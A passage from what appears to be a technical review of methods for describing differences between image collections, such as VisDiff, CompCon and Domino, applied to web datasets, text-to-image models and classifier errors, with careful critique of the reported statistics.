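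The kinds of information also overlap, so the shares in the table don't add up to 100%. Contours kept 82% of the lead and long captions kept 67%, a total of 149%. For example, a product on a plain background has few contours, and a caption can also mention the plain background. When Zeng and colleagues gave the network both contours and labelled boxes around the objects, its accuracy was 73.1%, the same as with contours alone.

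### Traces of image size

Some of what captions leave out may have little to do with what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that 20 experts in Liu and He's user study averaged 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou suspected that the network relied on image size. The three datasets differ in typical image size, and networks usually receive every image at one fixed size. Enlarging a small picture leaves different traces from shrinking a large one.

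To test this, they generated 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Three networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. In another test, they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 by 224, which evens out many of the traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Shrinking also removes fine detail from the scene, so the traces may not account for the whole drop.

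These results weaken one of Zeng and colleagues' conclusions. They used the autoencoder partly to suppress such traces, and took the small drop in accuracy (from 82.0% to 77.4%) as a sign that the traces matter less than content. But if enlarging a picture blurred it, the autoencoder's reconstruction will probably be blurry too.

Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and argue that the datasets differ much less in content than the usual test suggests. They sorted the images into three clusters using DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and the clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of the images. This probably understates the difference, because clusters follow the largest contrasts among the images, which may not be the contrasts between the datasets. If all three datasets contain people, landscapes and products in different proportions, the clusters may separate those subjects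 instead of the datasets. A classifier that read captions, which presumably contain few traces of image size, still identified the dataset correctly 64–66% of the time.

Processing could also distort CLIP-based rankings. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that similarity in models such as CLIP reflects JPEG compression and camera model as well as content. If set A contains heavily compressed web images and set B contains camera originals, a phrase's AUROC may partly reflect that difference. An auditor could compress and resize both sets in different ways and check whether the ranking changes.

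### Details that captions lose

Captions from newer models still leave out information. For *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models and human reviewers to help write 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. Each captioning model answered the questions from the images, and then a separate language model answered them from its captions. GPT-5 got about 98% right from the images, and the language model scored about nine points lower using GPT-5's captions. The drop was 9 to 16 points for the strong proprietary models and 11 to 32 points for the open ones. As in the dataset-guessing experiment, different models handled text and images, so the language model may have caused some of the drop.

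Increasing the average caption length from 21 words to 317 raised *CaptionQA* scores by about 34 points, but going from 317 to 471 added less than half a point. VisDiff's captions are shorter than any of these, at roughly eight words each. In the dataset-guessing experiment, long captions beat short ones by only 2.3 points. Length probably mattered less there because one sentence is enough to identify the general kind of picture, such as a product photograph, while the questions in *CaptionQA* are about particular details.

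Captions leave out more of some kinds of content than others. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) had a language model judge from captions whether an image showed a given attribute. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1. With captions from BLIP-2, the model that VisDiff uses, F1 was 0.64 for objects and 0.66 for actions, but 0.38 for textures, 0.37 for backgrounds and 0.27 for facial attributes. Captions often described a dotted pattern only as a "pattern".

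Choi and Lim's own method, which takes concepts directly from CLIP's image vectors, averaged 0.72, compared with 0.43 for captions from BLIP-2 and 0.58 for captions from the newer LLaVA-NeXT. The comparison favours their method, however, because they used labelled examples to choose the best concept and threshold for each attribute.

Such omissions can cause VisDiff to miss a large difference. Suppose 60% of the images in A and 20% of those in B show dotted patterns. A sample of 20 images from each set would include about 12 dotted images from A and 4 from B. If captions mention the dots only a quarter of the time, GPT-4 will receive about three captions that mention dots from A and one from B, a difference that is easy to overlook or dismiss as chance.

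### Descriptions of the three datasets

Zeng and colleagues first used recognition models trained on other datasets to count the objects in each image. YFCC had the most kinds of object per image and DataComp the fewest. Traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles suggested that an image came from YFCC, while dolls, rings and websites suggested CC or DataComp. A simple classifier given only the ImageNet objects present in an image identified its dataset correctly 52.0% of the time. This confirms that the objects differ between the datasets, though errors by the recognition models could contribute.

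They then applied a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to the long captions. Three of YFCC's five topics contained words for outdoor scenes, while "logo" and "design" appeared in the topics for CC and DataComp.

For fuller descriptions, they gave GPT-4o 120 captions from each dataset, without the datasets' names, and asked for two distinctive patterns per dataset. They did this ten times with new samples and had GPT-4o condense the results. Its summaries emphasized outdoor scenes and groups of people for YFCC, and isolated objects, plain backgrounds and digital graphics for DataComp. It described CC as a mixture. In a separate test, GPT-4o used 360 labelled captions to guess the source of new ones and was right 52.9% of the time. It had therefore picked up real differences, but fewer than the text classifier had.

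Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 produced similar summaries for YFCC and DataComp. The three models agreed less about CC, where GPT-4o listed weddings and concerts, Claude listed text and branding, and Llama listed city streets. The description of CC therefore deserves less trust.

To check five of the patterns, Zeng and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each image showed them. The answers supported the summaries, with more products and white backgrounds and fewer people in DataComp, and more outdoor scenes in YFCC. But LLaVA-1.5 had also generated the captions, so it could have repeated the same mistakes. The researchers inspected only a handful of its answers by hand.

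They also ran VisDiff, which uses a different captioning model and CLIP. It returned "outdoor sports activities" for YFCC compared with CC, and "product images" for DataComp compared with YFCC. The contrast between outdoor scenes and products is fairly reliable because, together with the object counts, several different models support it.

The evidence about people is less clear. VisDiff returned "interactions between people" for YFCC compared with CC, but Saleknia and Sabokrou describe CC as the dataset with a strong presence of people, often indoors or modelling clothes. Both could be right if YFCC has more groups and CC has more portraits. Saleknia and Sabokrou checked their themes with CLIP, which assigned 86% of the CC images they tested to the theme of people, indoor scenes and clothing. But they tested only the CC images in the cluster matched to CC, so the 86% doesn't apply to the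 whole dataset. Manually counting the people in a few hundred random images from each dataset would settle the question.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the differences to how each dataset was made. Flickr users upload personal photographs and landscapes, while DataComp's makers favoured images that resemble ImageNet's, which tend to centre on one object. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. Developers can still use such descriptions to rebalance their data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, breaks training images down into photographs, documents and kinds of graphics for this purpose.

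### Visual Chronicles: changes in two cities

Deng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Chronicles*, described how San Francisco and New York changed between 2011 and 2023, using 20 million Google Street View images of each city. Here the comparison is between earlier and later images of the same places. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Pro a dated series of images from one location, and ask what changed and between which images.
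2. Turn the descriptions of changes into vectors and cluster them to propose trends, such as "the storefront added tables and chairs outside".
3. For each proposed trend, have Gemini check the 1,500 changes with the most similar descriptions. Accept the trend if at least 500 of them fit.

The first step produced 3.6 million changes for San Francisco and 2.9 million for New York. A trend with 500 cases would make up only about 0.014% of San Francisco's changes, so small random samples like VisDiff's would almost certainly miss it. The third step checks each proposed trend against only the closest matches, which takes 4.6 hours for 200 trends. Checking them against every change would take 380 days with 64 copies of Gemini running in parallel.

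Deng and colleagues checked the first step against human labels for 200 locations. About 81% of the changes Gemini reported were real, and it found 90% of the changes people had marked. For the third step, people labelled 2,000 pairs of a change and a trend. Gemini's average precision was 87%, compared with 55% for CLIP's image vectors and 48% for random guessing. These comparisons with human labels are much stronger checks than having one model grade another. The shortcut gave the same verdict as the full check for 94% to 98% of 1,000 proposed trends, but this measures agreement with Gemini rather than with people.

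An error rate of 19% would mean nearly 700,000 false changes in San Francisco. If the errors are scattered across many subjects, few will add up to a trend, but a mistake that Gemini makes repeatedly could reach 500 cases.

One trend in San Francisco was an overpass painted blue, with 481 sightings since 2020 and five before. Deng and colleagues found a news report that the city had repainted its Central Freeway in "Coronado Blue", which is a good independent check. One paint job accounted for hundreds of sightings, so the number of sightings doesn't measure the number of events.

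The method also found 1,482 additions of outdoor dining in 2020–2022, up from 668 in 2017–2019. The increase is plausible, but these are counts rather than rates, so photographing shopping streets more often would also raise them. Deng and colleagues give a similar warning about solar panels, which seemed to cluster near a raised freeway. Cameras on the freeway may have had a better view of the roofs.

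### Grouping images before naming them

Visual Chronicles groups written descriptions, so it can't find a pattern that Gemini never mentions. *Niche vs. Cliché* (Siglidis and Belongie, 2026), a study of 160,742 film posters, instead groups posters by their image vectors first, then has a vision-language model name what up to six typical posters in each group have in common. A classifier searches for more posters of the same kind, and the vision-language model confirms each addition.

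This produced 3,037 named groups containing 91,265 posters. Siglidis and Belongie checked the groups against two collections of recurring designs that poster enthusiasts had compiled by hand. Their method found 11 of the 14 designs in one collection and 18 of the 25 in the other. This supports the groupings but doesn't test whether the names are accurate.

Even an accurate name can miss what makes a group distinctive. "Three people standing together" describes two of the groups, but they differ in visual style. The posters in one are 30 times as likely as posters in general to date from the 1920s, and those in the other are twice as likely to date from the 2010s.

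## Comparing text-to-image models

Collections of photographs differ in subject as well as style, so a description such as "outdoor sports activities" may only reflect what people chose to photograph. Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, allow a more controlled comparison because a researcher can give two models the same prompts. Any consistent difference between their images must then come from the models or their settings.

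### Two versions of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion in 2022. Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to describe how images from version 2.1 differ from those from version 1.4. They adapted the proposer to sample pairs of images that the two versions had made from the same prompt, and to give GPT-4 that prompt along with the captions. They captioned the images with LLaVA-1.5 because its captions are more detailed than BLIP-2's.

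VisDiff proposed its descriptions from 1,634 images per model, made with a set of test prompts, PartiPrompts. The researchers then scored the descriptions again on 10,000 images per model, made with prompts that real users wrote, from DiffusionDB. The table gives the AUROC of the top five descriptions for both sets of prompts.

| More true of version 2.1 | PartiPrompts | DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|
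| Vibrant colors | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Colorful and dynamic collages of shapes or items | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Reflective surfaces | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Strong contrast in colors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Artworks on stands or in frames | 0.64 | 0.66 |

CLIP produced both columns, but two pixel measurements provide independent checks.

For colour, Dunlap and colleagues computed average saturation. On PartiPrompts, it was 112.61 for version 2.1 and 110.45 for version 1.4. On DiffusionDB, it was 97.96 for version 2.1 and 93.49 for version 1.4. Version 2.1 was more saturated on both, as expected, but only by 2% and 5%.

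To find frames, they used an edge detector to search the 512-pixel-wide DiffusionDB images for straight white lines 5 to 20 pixels thick and more than 300 pixels long. It found such lines in 13.6% of the images from version 2.1 and 5.4% of those from version 1.4. The detector misses dark frames and probably counts some window frames and white walls. If these false positives accounted for three percentage points for each model, the rates without them would be 10.6% and 2.4%, which is a larger ratio.

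The frames are therefore the largest of the five findings, although they have the lowest AUROC. A user would notice a white border in one image out of seven, but a 5% change in saturation is hard to see. Even a perfect yes-or-no detector of these borders would have an AUROC of only 0.54, because most images lack them.

The small saturation gap also raises doubts about what CLIP measured. If the scores for "vibrant colors" are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.70 means that the two sets' average scores are about 0.74 standard deviations apart. A saturation gap of 4.47 would be that large only if the standard deviation across images were about 6, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255. Saturation must vary more than that in a collection that contains both pencil sketches and neon cityscapes. CLIP's scores probably reflect something besides average saturation, such as contrast or the number of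 different colours.

Some of the borders could also come from the negative prompt, a long list of things to avoid that Dunlap and colleagues gave both models. The list included "cropped" and "out of frame", and version 2.1 might respond more strongly to those words. Generating the images again without the negative prompt would show whether it contributes to the borders.

### Differences that depend on the prompt

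An average over all prompts can hide a habit that appears only for some of them. Suppose 2% of the prompts mention anger. One model adds flames to 60% of the resulting images, the other adds them to 5%, and neither draws flames for any other prompt. The difference score for "flames" over all prompts is

0.02 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.011

so its AUROC could not exceed about 0.506, even with a perfect judge. Almost any general difference in colour or style would rank higher. The proposer might not see the flames at all, since there is a 30% chance that none of the 60 prompts in its three samples mentions anger.

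Differences between two models can also cancel out in an average. If one model generates older nurses but younger carpenters than the other, the average age across both jobs may be the same for both models.

Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026) developed *PromptSplit*, a method for finding the prompts on which two models disagree. It multiplies the similarity of two prompts by the similarity of the images they produced, so two examples count as alike only if both their prompts and their images are alike. It searches for groups of examples that are common for one model and rare for the other. In a test with 20 prompts for handwritten digits, the researchers gave the two sets different images for ten prompts, such as grey digits where the prompt asked for coloured ones, and PromptSplit identified exactly those ten.

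Lotfian and colleagues also compared two image generators, PixArt-Σ and SDXL, on prompts about nine occupations. The models' images differed most for nurses and very little for judges. For carpenters and teachers, the researchers noticed some differences in age or gender. They had to look at the images to find these differences, because PromptSplit returns groups of prompts and images without describing what differs.

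### How CompCon works

CompCon describes both the visual difference and the kind of prompt that triggers it. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, presented it at the computer vision conference ICCV. It begins by looking for visual attributes:

1. Take 50 prompts and have each model generate three images per prompt.
2. For each prompt, arrange the images in a grid with one model's images above the other's. Ask GPT-4o which attributes appear more in the top row, in at most five words each.
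3. Use CLIP to score every attribute on all the starting prompts, and have a language model remove near-duplicates.

Each grid contains only six pictures, all made from the same prompt, so a small difference in style or background is easier to see than in VisDiff's grid of 40.

CompCon's divergence score is a yes-or-no judgment about one prompt. Let s₁ and s₂ be the CLIP scores between an attribute and the images from the first and second model. Then

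divergence = 1 if s₁ > t and s₁ − s₂ > δ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold t is meant to ensure that the first model's image shows the attribute, and δ is meant to ensure that the second model's image shows it less. On the benchmark, t was 0.2 and δ was 0.05. When there are several images per prompt, a prompt counts as diverging if most comparisons score 1.

For example, suppose the prompt is "a sketch of an angry robot", the attribute is "flames", and the three pairs of images have these hypothetical scores:

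| Pair | First model | Second model | Gap | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 (gap too small) |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0 (first score too low) |

Only one of the three pairs diverges, so the prompt doesn't count. If the second model's score in pair 2 were 0.18 instead of 0.20, two pairs would diverge and the prompt would count. The wording of the attribute could cause a change that small.

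CompCon sets t to 0 when it first ranks the attributes. CLIP scores for real images and phrases are rarely negative, so in practice only the gap matters at that stage. An attribute can then score well even if neither image shows it, like the seagulls that VisDiff ranked too high. Dunlap and colleagues report that CLIP caused a significant share of CompCon's failures. It marked one prompt as diverging for "glowing red eyes" when neither image showed them, and another for "formal attire" when both images did.

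### Searching for the trigger

CompCon then uses an evolutionary search to find out which prompts trigger an attribute. It sorts the starting prompts into diverging and non-diverging ones and repeats the following steps:

1. Give GPT-4o up to 25 prompts of each kind, and ask what the diverging ones have in common.
2. Have GPT-4o write 25 new prompts that fit this description without mentioning the attribute.
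3. Generate images from the new prompts with both models, and compute the share of prompts that diverge.
4. Add the new prompts to the two groups, and use them to revise the description.

The program keeps the description with the highest share. In a comparison of PixArt-Alpha and SDXL-Lightning, the share for "wet streets" rose from 8% in the first round to 52% in the last, and the share for "mandala circular designs" rose from 12% to 76%.

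Testing each description on new prompts is a strength, because the program can't succeed just by fitting the prompts it started with. But the final shares are probably somewhat too high, since picking the best of several rounds favours lucky ones. With 25 prompts per round, a share of 52% is 13 prompts, and the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. One more set of prompts, written from the final description and used only once, would give a fairer estimate.

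The description may also miss the real trigger. GPT-4o writes the new prompts with earlier ones as examples, so they can share features that the description doesn't mention. For one attribute, "menacing appearance", the description was about giving emotions to objects, but most of the prompts also used alliteration, as in "horrified hamburger" and "nervous notebook". Rewriting those prompts without alliteration would show whether it matters.

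### A benchmark with planted differences

Nobody knows in advance how two real models differ, so Dunlap and colleagues built a benchmark, ID², by introducing 60 known differences into images from a single model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. To link neon colours with peaceful scenes, for example, GPT-4o wrote a prompt about a quiet lake at dawn and a second version that added neon colours. Stable Diffusion generated images from both prompts, and the two sets were treated as the output of two different models.

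Each planted difference covers 50 prompts, with three pairs of images per prompt. Another 200 prompts are distractors, where both groups use the same prompt and their images differ only by chance. The attribute is therefore relevant to only a fifth of the prompts.

GPT-4o compared each result with the planted answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The attribute score covers the visual difference and the description score covers the kind of prompt.

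| Method | Attribute score, top 1 / top 5 | Description score, top 1 / top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CompCon (five rounds) | 0.60 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.78 |
| CompCon (one round) | same attributes | 0.59 / 0.72 |
| VisDiff | 0.47 / 0.62 | not applicable |
| Word frequencies in captions or prompts | 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| GPT-4o with captions and prompts only | 0.08 / 0.24 | 0.03 / 0.28 |

CompCon led VisDiff by 0.13 for the top attribute but by 0.06 for the best of five, so VisDiff often proposed a good answer and ranked it too low. When the planted attribute was Venetian blinds, CompCon returned "striped window blinds", while VisDiff returned "wooden floor", probably because the captions didn't mention the blinds.

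Some of CompCon's lead could come from its use of GPT-4o to process the images, while VisDiff relied on captions from the older LLaVA-1.5. When the researchers used IDEFICS, a small open model, for this step instead, CompCon's top attribute score fell only to 0.56. When they also replaced the language model with an open one, it fell to 0.39. The researchers say this fully open version still beats the other methods, but its score is below VisDiff's 0.47.

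GPT-4o seems adequate as a judge for comparing methods. Three people scored 25 results with the same instructions. Weighted kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.635 between people and GPT-4o and 0.667 between people. With only 25 results, that difference means little. The instructions are lenient, though, since "a red color palette" earns half a mark when the answer is "flames".

A larger limitation is that the differences in ID² were easy to isolate. The altered prompts name the attribute, so it tends to be obvious in the picture, and the distractors have no systematic difference. Two real models usually differ slightly in lighting, texture or composition on every prompt, and a method has to pick out a difference such as flames from among these smaller ones. A score of 0.60 on ID² therefore doesn't mean that 60% of CompCon's findings about real models are correct.

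ID² also provides little evidence about false positives. In a separate test, the researchers inserted five random attributes into the process for ten of the planted differences. The highest score for a random attribute was 1%, compared with 15% for real ones. But random attributes are easy to reject, and a plausible mistake, such as "formal attire" for a picture of an office, would be a harder test.

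### Flames, wet streets and race

For their main comparison of real models, Dunlap and colleagues combined art styles, adjectives and subjects into prompts such as "a cartoon of a sad building". Using CompCon, they found that PixArt draws flames for prompts about anger and other strong emotions, and wet streets for prompts about sadness or desolation in cities. SDXL-Lightning draws circular mandala patterns for serene or cosmic prompts.

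CompCon also reports "decay" in PixArt's images of abandoned places. Here PixArt follows the prompts better, since they asked for run-down scenes that SDXL-Lightning often failed to draw. With flames, PixArt adds something the prompt didn't request. CompCon reports both results in the same form, so a user has to read the prompts to tell which model has the problem.

The researchers also used 252 prompts about professions, in forms such as "a woman who works as a baker". Using CompCon, they found that PixArt tends to show old men in traditional professions, and that SDXL-Lightning tends to show women in office jobs wearing glasses. They also found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 shows more African American people in media and communication jobs than the model it was compared with. They call this difference significant and show example images, but give no percentages or statistical test.

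For real models, the researchers set t and δ separately for each finding, after inspecting prompts that the program had labelled as diverging. This meant a person checked whether CLIP's labels made sense, but the thresholds also determine how many prompts count as diverging, so the resulting shares are not comparable across attributes. A stricter procedure would be to choose the thresholds on one group of prompts and report the share on another.

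Supporting the claim about media jobs would first require counting how often the difference appears. Each model made 756 images, three per prompt. If four of the professions are in media, with three prompts each, only 36 of each model's starting images show media jobs. The search adds more images, but it selects prompts on which the models are likely to diverge, so those images can't provide a fair estimate of the rate. A fair estimate would need a new set of images, judged by people who don't know which model made each one.

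The count would also have to include other jobs. Suppose Stable Diffusion 3.5 shows African American people in 30% of its pictures of media workers and the other model does so in 5%. If the figures for all other jobs are 28% and 4%, the models differ in general and media has almost nothing to do with it. The difference specific to media would be

(30 − 5) − (28 − 4) = 1 percentage point

Even a confirmed difference would not show which model is biased. Stable Diffusion 3.5 might overrepresent African American people in these jobs, or the other model might underrepresent them. Judging this requires a standard from outside the two image sets, such as employment figures or equal representation.

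### Searching a single model for bias

OpenBias, which D'Incà and colleagues introduced in 2024, examines one model at a time. A language model reads captions and proposes possible biases, such as the gender of a doctor. A vision-language model then checks the generated images for these biases.

Dunlap and colleagues, who developed CompCon, ran OpenBias on their own prompts. It identified age and gender biases but not the flames, the wet streets or the women with glasses. This is plausible because OpenBias chooses what to check from the text of the prompts. It is easy to guess from "a person who works as a baker" that the baker's gender is worth checking, but not from "a sad cityscape" that wet streets are. However, Dunlap and colleagues chose all three examples from differences CompCon had already found, and they did not report what OpenBias found that CompCon missed.

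Comparing two models does not reveal biases they share. If both draw 95% of nurses as women, CompCon will find no difference. Such shared biases seem likely, because many generators learn from similar images on the web. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is fair, and not only how it differs from a competitor, also needs a method that examines one model on its own.

### Current image generators

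The models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared newer ones, the four highest-ranked open models on a public leaderboard in June 2026: HiDream-O1, FLUX.2, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. Each model generated 4,000 images from the same prompts. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict which model had made an image, much as others had trained them to predict which dataset an image came from.

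| What the classifier received | Accuracy (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Original images | 100.0% |
| 38 measurements of texture | 99.8% |
| Depth maps | 87.7% |
| Images reduced to 2 by 2 pixels | 84.7% |
| Descriptions of the background | 71.8% |
| Descriptions of the style | 68.8% |
| Outlines of the main objects | 59.5% |

The last three kinds of evidence in words or outlines gave results well above chance, so people could put some of the differences into words. But classifiers identified the model more reliably from four coloured pixels than from a description of the background. This comparison is rough because the classifiers were different, but colour and brightness evidently differ a great deal between these models. All the images were the same size, so the traces of resizing that complicated the comparison of web datasets are not a concern here.

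Peng and colleagues had three captioning models describe the backgrounds, then looked for words that indicated the same generator in all three sets of captions. They found "window" and "brick" for HiDream, "warm" for FLUX.2, "sunlit" for HunyuanImage, and "dark" and "green" for Qwen-Image. Because all three captioning models agreed, these words are less likely to result from one model's mistake. The words mark differences among these four generators, so adding a fifth could change the list.

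A test with people shows that descriptions of this kind can be useful. After studying nine images from each of two models, 69 participants sorted ten new ones by model and got 62.6% right, against 50% by chance. Another 61 participants, who also received a hint to compare style, texture and background, got 71.6% right. The hint named only general areas to look at, so a test of the descriptions themselves would need to give people specific ones, such as that one model's backgrounds are "warm".

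Such differences can disappear in an overall score. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) found that the two leading models, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, had similar totals but made somewhat different errors. FLUX.2 more often violated physics, while Gemini more often added things the prompt didn't describe. The benchmark counts errors from a fixed list, so it can give error rates, which CompCon doesn't, but only for the listed errors.

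### Before and after preference training

Two text-to-image models usually differ in their data, design and training, so comparing their images can't show which of these caused a given difference. Comparing images from one model before and after a single change comes much closer to identifying the cause.

Many developers train image models further to produce pictures that people prefer, using a reward model that predicts people's preferences from earlier choices. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a smaller face generator this way. After each of three rounds, they generated 5,000 images and used a classifier to estimate how attractive the faces were. Attractiveness rose for both models, and the faces became noticeably younger and more female.

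Other experiments in the paper suggest why. In a study with 47 participants, people tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive, even when they were asked about image quality and both faces were real photographs. The researchers also edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Of these, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five preference-based reward models they tested.

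Comparing images from before and after preference training gives much better evidence of a cause than comparing Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. But Mannering and colleagues measured only attributes they had chosen in advance, using a classifier trained on labels for celebrity photographs. Preference training might also change the lighting, clothes or backgrounds. CompCon could search the same images for such changes, and people could then count the ones it finds.

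Reward models can affect images even when the generator stays the same. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted only a generator's random starting noise to raise the reward. The prompts named an occupation but no race or gender. With the reward model HPS, 89% of the images that first showed a person classified as non-White showed one classified as White after the adjustment. With ImageReward, the figure was 76%.

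CLIP also classified the pictures by comparing each one with photographs of people who had reported their own race. HPS is a modified version of CLIP, so the classifier and the reward could share a bias about what makes a face look White. Abdel Magid and colleagues also found consistent racial differences when they scored matched sets of pictures directly, so the result is less likely to be only a classifier error. Human judgments of a sample of the before-and-after images would be a more independent check.

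*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, found that preference training can reduce some ethnic imbalances while making the people shown less diverse overall. A single bias score could therefore improve even as the videos show a narrower range of people.

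## Explaining the errors of image classifiers

The comparisons so far have been between images from different sources, such as two datasets or two image generators. To study a classifier's errors, we can instead split a single dataset into misclassified images (the target set) and correctly classified images (the reference set). A description that is true more often of the target set can suggest where the classifier fails.

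Such a description says how common a feature is among errors and among correct answers. An auditor usually wants to know how often the classifier fails when the feature is present. If e is the overall error rate, p the share of errors with the feature and q the share of correctly classified images with it, then

error rate with the feature = e × p / (e × p + (1 − e) × q)

Suppose a classifier gets 25% of images wrong, and people appear in 30% of the misclassified images and 20% of the others. Its error rate is then 33% when people appear and 23% when they don't. CLIP scores don't provide the share of images in each set that have a feature, so someone has to count them.

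### People in ResNet's errors

Dunlap and colleagues applied VisDiff to ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two widely used classifiers trained on ImageNet. The target set contained the images that both networks misclassified. The two highest-ranked descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". The other three in the top five described electronics, marketplaces and household objects in odd places.

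To check the finding about people, the researchers used the object detector DETR to find the ImageNet photographs that show a person. They kept only the classes in which roughly half the photographs show one.

| Classifier | Accuracy with people | Accuracy without people | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.24% | 69.96% | 2.72 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.75% | 72.30% | 3.55 |
| Both combined | 74.86% | 77.32% | 2.46 |

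DETR wasn't used to produce the description, so this check independently supports the claim that ResNet does worse when people are present. It doesn't test whether interaction matters, since DETR would also count a bystander. The paper doesn't give the number of images. With 1,000 of each kind, the margin of error on ResNet-50's gap would be about four points, larger than the gap itself. With 10,000 of each, the margin would be about 1.3 points.

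Even if the gap is real, it explains few of the errors. If half the images show people, raising ResNet-50's accuracy on them to 69.96% would remove only about 4% of its errors. People would appear in 52% of the misclassified images and 49% of the others, so a perfect person detector would have an AUROC of 0.516. The description may have ranked near the top because no single feature accounts for many of ResNet's errors, or because CLIP responded to something besides people.

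### Where CLIP does better than ResNet

Dunlap and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with a large CLIP model. ResNet-50 got 75% of ImageNet right and CLIP 72%, but CLIP lost less accuracy on ImageNetV2. To find out where the two differ, the researchers took the 100 ImageNet classes in which CLIP had the largest lead. The target set contained the images that CLIP got right and ResNet got wrong, and the reference set contained all the others.

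The top descriptions mentioned brands and product labels, close-ups of everyday objects and, again, people interacting with objects. The researchers then ran VisDiff separately on the five classes with the largest leads, including these four:

| Class | CLIP's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Top description of the images only CLIP got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco shop | 96% | 50% | Sign hanging from the side of a building |
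| Digital watch | 88% | 52% | Watches displayed in a group |
| Pot pie | 98% | 66% | Comparison of food size to coins |
| Toyshop | 92% | 60% | People shopping in store |

The 96% and 50% accuracies are for all tobacco shops, not just those with signs. CLIP is therefore much better at this class, but signs may not be the reason. The accuracies are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that the researchers used ImageNet's 50 validation images per class. In that case, CLIP got 48 tobacco shops right and ResNet got 25, so the target set has between 23 and 25 images. As with ImageNetV2's small classes, the ranker would then have scored descriptions on nearly the same target images used to generate them.

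The ranker is also a CLIP model, which creates another problem. By construction, the target set contains images that CLIP matched to the right class name. Any sentence describing a typical tobacco shop may therefore score higher on these images than on the reference set, which includes the shops that CLIP failed to recognize.

Other research supports the idea that text matters to CLIP. Dunlap and colleagues cite a well-known example in which CLIP classifies an apple with the word "iPod" on it as an iPod. One could run a similar test on the tobacco shops by blurring the lettering on their signs and classifying the photographs again. If the signs explain CLIP's lead, its accuracy should fall much more than ResNet's.

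On ImageNetV2, the same comparison produced descriptions of daytime outdoor scenes, social gatherings and people handling objects. The researchers link this to their finding that ImageNetV2 has more social-media photographs of people. That could help explain why CLIP loses less accuracy there, but they did not measure how much of CLIP's advantage comes from these photographs.

### Domino

VisDiff treats all the errors as one set, although a classifier may fail in several unrelated ways. Methods designed for errors often look for separate groups of similar images with a high error rate, which researchers call slices. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, find the groups first and name them afterwards:

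1. Turn each image into a vector with CLIP, or with a similar model trained on medical images and reports.
2. Sort the images into clusters whose members have similar vectors, true labels and predicted labels.
3. Average the vectors in each cluster and subtract the average for its most common class. From a list of thousands of phrases, return the one whose vector fits the result best.

In the second step, how well an image fits a cluster depends on the product

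P(cluster) × P(vector | cluster) × P(true label | cluster)^γ × P(predicted label | cluster)^γ

When γ is large, the images in a cluster mostly share one kind of error, such as the classifier reporting birds where there are none, while with a small γ the images mostly look alike.

The subtraction in the third step resembles VisDiff's feature-based proposer, but it should work better here than it did on cats and dogs. Both averages are of images from the same class, so the subtraction leaves whatever is unusual about the cluster.

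To test Domino, the researchers set up 1,235 cases with a known error group, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each group caused errors because it was rare in the training data, broke a correlation that the classifier had learned, or had many wrong labels. Domino identified the known group in 36% of the cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On photographs, the first phrase in its description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the errors.

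When a learned correlation caused the errors, the much simpler method of grouping images only by true and predicted label beat Domino's clustering. For example, if a bird classifier relies on sky, its false positives will mostly be images of empty sky, and the labels are enough to find that group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give users a false sense of security, since a classifier may fail on groups that the tool doesn't find. In their tests, Domino missed such groups in nearly two-thirds of cases.

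### Bias-to-Text

Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, is closer to VisDiff. It captions the misclassified images of one class, extracts common keywords from the captions and uses CLIP to give each keyword a score:

score = average similarity to misclassified images − average similarity to correctly classified images

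One test used a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA's celebrity photographs. For blond people it labelled not blond, "man" scored 1.06 and "actress" scored −1.63 (the scale appears to be cosine similarity times 100). Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. For misclassified waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61, while "bird" scored −0.09 because it fits the correctly classified images equally well.

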